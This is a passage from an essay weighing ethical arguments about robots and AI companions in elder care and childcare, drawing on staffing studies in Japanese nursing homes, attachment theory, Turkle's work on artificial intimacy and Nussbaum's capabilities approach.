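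In a second study, *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026) tried to show that the robots caused the change. Homes that buy robots may differ from others in many ways, so the team used differences in how many robots Japan's regional governments planned to subsidise. They compared 857 nursing homes in 2017, of which 26% had at least one robot. In a plain comparison, homes with robots had 3–8% more staff. When the team used the subsidies to isolate the effect of the robots, they estimated that robots increased the number of care workers by 28% and nurses by 39%. Managers were also less likely to say that keeping staff was a problem.

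These results count against the claim that robots inevitably replace people. The law required one caregiver for every three residents, and the homes averaged more than twice that. Many could therefore have cut staff but apparently didn't. The shortage of workers probably explains much of this. Sparrow argues that robots can solve a shortage only by replacing people, but if nobody has applied for a job, a robot that does some of the work doesn't take a visitor away from anyone.

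The results don't show that residents got more human contact, though. All of the increase came from non-regular staff. The number of non-regular care workers roughly doubled, while the estimate for regular staff was negative but not statistically significant. Eggleston and colleagues had no data on hours worked, so they couldn't calculate staff time per resident. A home could employ more part-timers and provide little extra time. Recognition, in Sparrow's sense, also depends on someone knowing the resident as a particular person, which is harder for a temporary worker who comes twice a week.

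The homes were also all non-profit, whereas the Sparrows worried most about businesses, although Sparrow expects charities and governments to follow them. Nearly 15% of the homes used monitoring robots and fewer than 3% had robots for communication, so hardly any of the robots resembled the tireless talking robots in the white building. According to a 2024 review that Eggleston and colleagues cite, care robots outside Japan haven't yet brought the lighter workload that nursing staff want. Where robots save little work, managers can't cut many jobs, but tired caregivers don't get much rest either.

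## The Sharkeys and Turkle: deception, attachment and simulated company

Critics object that the comfort of a machine's company depends on a deception, and that people who get used to it, especially children, will get less out of their relationships with other people. Both objections would stand even if every home kept all its staff, and the Japanese staffing results can't show whether a machine's company is good for anyone.

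### Does a robot pet deceive its owner?

Robert Sparrow made the charge of deception in a 2002 paper about robotic dogs. He argued that owners benefit much from a robot pet only if they mistake it, at some level, for a real animal. In his view, people have a weak duty to see the world accurately, and owners who indulge in this kind of sentimentality breach it. He concluded that designers who encourage the mistake also act wrongly.

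Noel and Amanda Sharkey doubt that old people have to be mistaken about a robot to benefit from it. In *Granny and the robots* they suggest that an old person can enjoy acting as if a robot understood her while knowing that it doesn't. Some of the benefit also comes from other people. An 84-year-old man recovering from a stroke talked to his children much more after he got the robotic dog AIBO, because it gave them all something to talk about, which didn't require him to believe anything false about the dog.

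Pearson and Borenstein reply that whether a deception is acceptable depends on the context. People accept it from actors and novelists, and from acquaintances who say they are fine when they are not. Pearson and Borenstein also ask who is doing the deceiving, since people can deceive themselves about a robot, or other people can mislead them.

This works for an adult who knows what she has bought, just as a theatre audience knows it is watching a play. A woman with advanced dementia may not know that the seal on her lap is a robot, and may not remember if someone tells her. Pearson and Borenstein say that designers should avoid "morally problematic deception" of vulnerable people, but they don't say which deceptions are problematic, which is the point in dispute.

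In *The crying shame of robot nannies*, Sharkey and Sharkey argue that whether an illusion is harmful depends on its context. An optical illusion on paper is entertainment, they say, but the same illusion painted on a road could make drivers crash. With a care robot, the illusion becomes harmful when it lures a child into a false relationship or makes parents overestimate what the machine can do. This attention to context puts the Sharkeys closer to Pearson and Borenstein than to Sparrow on deception. Their point about parents is probably the more useful one, since parents decide how long to leave a child with the robot.

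It is hard to say what children actually believe about robots. Sharkey and Sharkey describe a study in which Kahn and colleagues watched preschoolers play with AIBO and with a stuffed dog. The children gave similar answers about both, and around two-thirds of them credited AIBO with mental states. But they mistreated the stuffed dog 184 times and the robot only 39 times. (Pearson and Borenstein, who cite the same study, point out that the children may simply have been more afraid of the robot.)

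Turkle and colleagues introduced sixty children aged five to thirteen to Cog and Kismet, two robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. When Kismet did not answer, children decided it was deaf, ill, shy or asleep. Even after the researchers showed them how the robots worked, the children still saw the robots as possible friends. Telling a child that a robot is only a machine may therefore do little to change how she feels about it.

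Pearson and Borenstein also borrow Coeckelbergh's argument that, because nobody has direct access to another person's inner states, a child's beliefs about people may be no more accurate than her beliefs about robots. But a girl who thinks her father is angry when he is only tired is still right that he feels something, whereas she would be wrong to think that her robot feels anything.

Sorell and Draper (2017) would count a robot as deceptive only if its design led people to believe it was a real human or animal. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) consider this a demanding standard. AIBO would not count as deceptive, because hardly anyone takes it for a living dog. But a child can know that AIBO isn't a dog and still think it likes her, and that belief worries the Sharkeys.

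### Robotic pets in care homes

*Granny and the robots* lists six concerns about robots for older people:

- they may have less human contact
- they may feel like objects and lose control over their lives
- they may lose privacy
- they may lose personal liberty
- robots may deceive them or treat them like children
- it is unclear how much control a confused person should have over a robot, and who is responsible if something goes wrong.

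The Sharkeys still welcome robots under certain conditions, and reject a blanket ban because it would give up too many benefits. They suggest guidelines on how long anyone may be left alone with a robot, and a rule that a robot must ask before lifting someone. A companion robot might also alert caregivers when its owner has had too little company. Pearson and Borenstein could accept nearly all of this.

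In the best-known early trial, by Banks and colleagues (2008), some residents of long-term care facilities spent time with an AIBO robot, some with a living dog, and a control group with neither. The robot reduced loneliness compared with the control group, and did so as well as the dog. In another study, Wada and Shibata filmed care-home residents with the robotic seal Paro. The residents talked to each other more, and physiological measures showed less stress.

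*Granny and the robots* objects that these results depend on what the robot is compared with. Someone in solitary confinement would also benefit from a robot. A fairer test would compare it with a neck massage, or with a person who sits and chats. Novelty may also explain part of the effect. The director of one Japanese care home said that residents liked a talking robot called ifbot for about a month, and that stuffed animals were more popular.

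In 2012, Sharkey and Sharkey wrote in *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care* that they knew of no study directly comparing robot company with human company for older people. Pearson and Borenstein cite the Banks trial as evidence that robotic dogs can reduce loneliness. The trial does support that, which is useful to a home that can't keep animals. But by their own standard, a home should also ask what else it could offer a lonely resident, and the trial can't be used to answer that because it didn't compare the dogs with a human visitor. A living dog also serves one capability that a robotic dog doesn't, since Nussbaum's list includes relations with other species.

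### Can a child attach to a robot?

In their 2012 chapter, the Sharkeys conclude that robots could benefit older people, especially by helping them stay independent at home, but that robot childcare carries too many risks to be viable. They rely on attachment theory, which holds that a young child needs a lasting emotional bond with a consistent caregiver to develop well.

Their argument begins with evidence that small children bond with robots. Tanaka and colleagues put a humanoid robot called QRIO in a day-care centre for five months, and toddlers aged 10 to 24 months bonded with it more than with a teddy bear. Ten-year-old Melanie took a robotic doll home for several weeks and told Turkle's team that the doll now knew her better and had become more outgoing.

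But a bond isn't enough to make a child securely attached. According to the research that Sharkey and Sharkey review, that takes a caregiver who notices her signals and responds to them promptly and appropriately. A robot that giggles when a toddler pats its head is responding to her, but an appropriate response depends on knowing why she did something. A child crying over a lost toy needs something different from a child crying because someone has hurt her, even though both may have the same expression.

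A well-known experiment shows how much babies rely on their mother's expression. Researchers place a ten-month-old in front of what looks like a sheer drop, covered with clear plastic. The baby crawls across to a toy on the other side if the mother smiles and nods, but backs away if she looks frightened. A robot could easily smile or frown, but it would first have to work out what the baby was about to do and whether that was sensible.

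The Sharkeys conclude that a child raised mostly by a robot would at best be insecurely attached to it, and might develop a serious disorder. They give a "resounding 'no'" to a robot as a substitute nanny or primary carer, but say that a couple of hours a day with one is unlikely to be worse than watching television, provided adults are careful about what the robot may do.

Their evidence about harm comes from neglected children, from mothers who were depressed or withdrawn, and from Harry Harlow's experiments with baby monkeys in the 1950s, not from children whom robots have looked after. Harlow's monkeys clung to a cloth-covered dummy and were braver when it was there, but they grew up rocking, clutching themselves and behaving abnormally toward other monkeys. They developed more normally if the dummy swung from the ceiling, and better still if they lived with dogs. So a responsive robot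 might do less damage than a dummy, but nobody knows how much less, and no one could ethically raise a child with a robot to find out.

Bryson, in *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage*, accuses the Sharkeys of exaggerating the threat. Sharkey and Sharkey (2010), in *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door*, reply to their critics that they chose the extreme case deliberately, as engineers test a system until it breaks and then work backwards to find where the trouble began. The method is reasonable, but most of the analysis remains to be done, because few parents would leave a baby entirely to a robot, while many might do so for an afternoon.

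Pearson and Borenstein agree with the Sharkeys about the extreme case. They think it is probably unwise to let a robot be the only caregiver that feeds and holds an infant, and they worry about a child who depends on a robot before she can understand what it is. They think bonding with a robot may be acceptable if the child is also bonding with a main human caregiver. Some of the Sharkeys' other critics hold broadly similar views. Petters and colleagues doubt that a child would attach to a robot if people were around. Zoll and Spielhagen think that even part-time robot care could affect attachment, and that anyone who wants to use it should first show that it benefits children.

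Pearson and Borenstein's comparison with television, and their call for moderation, help less with intermediate amounts of use. The Sharkeys point out that a child in front of a television soon gets restless, so her parent has to keep looking in. A robot that follows her around, talks to her and keeps her safe removes that limit. It has to, because a busy parent has little reason to buy one that needs constant checking. Such a robot is hard to use in moderation because its main attraction is that the parent can stay away longer. In an online review that the Sharkeys could not authenticate, a mother described finding her 18-month-old asleep around a Hello Kitty robot at one in the morning. She was glad not to have heard the usual crying while she worked.

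The Sharkeys also raise a problem for the idea that a robot should do the chores while the parent plays. A baby comes to know her caregiver partly through being bathed, dressed, fed and changed. These chores are a large part of their relationship, so a robot that took them over could weaken it even if the parent used the free time well. Pearson and Borenstein mostly have older disabled children in mind, for whom an hour of play may well be worth more than an hour of being lifted and fed.

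### Turkle on settling for less

Turkle also worries about people who are in no danger of an attachment disorder. She thinks machines that simulate feeling lead people to accept less from each other. She told a conference in 2023 that "we have come to expect more from technology and less from each other" (*Why virtual isn’t actual, especially when it comes to friends*, *Harvard Gazette*, 2023).

Much of Turkle's evidence comes from observing individuals closely. Pearson and Borenstein retell several cases from *Alone Together*. One girl thought a robot wouldn't talk to her because it disliked her, but it was malfunctioning. Six-year-old Edward told the robot Kismet to shut up and pushed objects into its mouth, ordering it to chew. These cases show that robots can stir up strong feelings, including unpleasant ones, but they don't show how often this happens or whether the feelings carry over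 to people.

In Turkle's 2006 research with colleagues, some older people wanted to know how the robots worked, while others were happy to take them as they seemed. They felt they had permission to play because the researchers presented the robots as a valued activity for adults. This counts somewhat against the fear that robot pets infantilise people. Turkle's team were still uneasy about a grandparent who says "I love you" to a robot that says it back.

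Pearson and Borenstein use one of Turkle's own cases against her. A 17-year-old told Turkle that he would prefer a robot's undivided attention to his father's, which was always split between him and a wireless device. Pearson and Borenstein agree that it would be better if the father put the device away, but say this might take months or years of therapy, while his son is growing up. A robot could offer some companionship while a parent is failing to provide it.

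The boy's preference looks like an adaptive one, since he had presumably stopped expecting much from his father. He seems to want attention rather than a robot, and buying him one might make things worse by relieving the father of some guilt. Pearson and Borenstein cite Turkle's warning against using robots as a "technological fix" for people who lack social skills, and a similar warning applies here. Their reply is more convincing for parents who can't do better, like the exhausted parents of disabled children in their main argument, than for a father who could switch off his phone.

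### Machines that talk

Paro makes only seal noises, but Turkle's recent work is about machines that speak. In *Reclaiming Conversation in the Age of AI*, a preface published in August 2025, she recalls demonstrating a talking version of ChatGPT to her former classmates. Its voice pauses for emphasis and catches in a way that sounds like concern. Turkle calls what such programs offer "artificial intimacy", which is also the title of her 2026 book. In an essay with the same title, Cooperman (2026) quotes her as saying that "whenever a program says 'I,' it's a deception".

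Taken literally, this seems too strong. Most adults who talk to a chatbot know it is a program, much as an audience knows an actor isn't really in love. Laine Perfas (2026), in *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What’s the harm?*, describes the book as a response to a "fundamental lie we're telling ourselves", which is closer to the self-deception Pearson and Borenstein allowed for.

Turkle's argument about standards applies even if no one is deceived. "We start to judge our human interactions by what the chatbot can deliver," she told Hayes (2026), in *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are*. A chatbot is always available and never has troubles of its own to discuss, so a friend may seem demanding by comparison. According to the MIT page for Turkle's *Artificial Intimacy*, over 70% of teenagers and nearly a third of American adults relied on AI for companionship and emotional support as of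 2025. Even if those figures are right, they measure how many people use AI this way, not whether it lowers what people expect of each other. To test that, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and track changes in their friendships.

Around 2010 the Sharkeys expected robots to be able to hold superficially convincing conversations with small children within five to ten years, but this took slightly longer. In *When AI Goes to the Nursery*, Hirsh-Pasek (2026) says that AI toys sold as "social companions" flooded the market by November 2025, promising love and friendship. She thinks researchers should assess these toys separately from products meant to support learning.

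*Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* (Spichak, 2026) reports on a small study in which AI toys did badly at play. A toy could not always tell a parent from a child when they were playing together. When a child told it to go to sleep, it replied that it didn't sleep. When a five-year-old said "I love you", it reminded the child to keep to the guidelines.

These failures are awkward for both sides. Pearson and Borenstein hoped that robots would give children more room to be imaginative, and this toy ended the game. But what it said about sleep was true, so an honest toy isn't necessarily a good one. The Sharkeys' remarks about teddy bears suggest that a child who makes her bear talk is in charge of the pretence and knows that it is one. A good toy would probably follow her lead in a game of bedtime without telling her, outside the game, that it loves her.

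Spichak also reports that there is almost no research on how these toys affect young children's neurodevelopment, although companies have sold millions of them. In *What we still don’t know about AI and children’s relationships*, Shah and Murphy-Reuter (2026) likewise find little data on what happens when children form relationships with AI. Attachment theory gives good reasons for caution with babies and toddlers, but nobody yet knows how many hours with a talking toy are too many.

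### Amanda Sharkey tries the capabilities approach

In *Robots and Human Dignity* (2014), Amanda Sharkey, one of the critics, assesses robots for older people by Pearson and Borenstein's own standard, Nussbaum's list of capabilities. She finds gains and losses for each kind of robot.

Assistive robots such as powered suits could let a frail person move around to visit friends or go to a concert. But a robot that lifted her like an object would humiliate her. Monitoring robots could protect her health and connect her with relatives, who might then visit less. A monitoring robot that blocked the door would limit her freedom to move.

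Companion robots could support play, emotions and affiliation. Sharkey cites a report of a woman with dementia who, after more than a year without speaking, pulled a Paro toward her, stroked it and began to talk about the animals on the farm where she grew up. Afterwards she communicated a little with staff and family. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how a robot might help someone start communicating with people again. Sharkey thinks such evidence suggests that the Sparrows' fear of reduced human contact may be unnecessary, though she asks for more detailed studies. She also notes that a neglected person might play with a robot pet because there is nothing else to do, and feel humiliated.

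One of her several objections to the capabilities approach itself is that it doesn't explicitly include privacy, which always seems to come up in reports on dignity in care. She thinks a right to privacy could be derived from the part of affiliation that rules out humiliation. Nussbaum's list also includes freedom from unwarranted search, but this seems to be meant more for police searches than for a daughter checking on her parent through a camera.

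Sharkey also complains that all ten capabilities carry equal weight, when education and the right to seek work probably matter less late in life. Nussbaum could reply that an old man who has the right to work loses nothing by not using it. That reply doesn't help a care home with a limited budget decide what to pay for first.

The related objection about trade-offs is harder to answer. Suppose a robot stops a woman with mild dementia from leaving her house at night. It restricts her movement but may let her live at home for years longer, with more freedom than a care home would give her. Nussbaum rules out such trade-offs, though Sharkey notes that Nussbaum has since accepted, drawing on work by Wolff and De-Shalit, that some capabilities can take priority in tragic choices. Some capabilities, such as affiliation, help to secure others, and some deprivations, such as constant humiliation,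 damage many at once. This gives some guidance on what to protect first, and suggests being very reluctant to save money by cutting visits.

Sharkey's most important objection is that Nussbaum's list of capabilities doesn't distinguish real company from simulated company, because Nussbaum wrote it without considering that machines might replace people. This is mostly right. The list counts attachments to things as well as people, so a woman's fondness for her robotic seal qualifies, and a chat with a robot might pass as one of its "various forms of social interaction". But the list also includes showing concern for "other human beings" and loving "those who love and care for us". A robot isn't a human being and can't love anyone, so it fits neither description. Sharkey suggests that the list may need changing, or that people may have to insist on a right to care from human beings at least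 some of the time. Pearson and Borenstein already assume that human caregivers will be present much of the time, so they could adopt such a right without giving up their standard.
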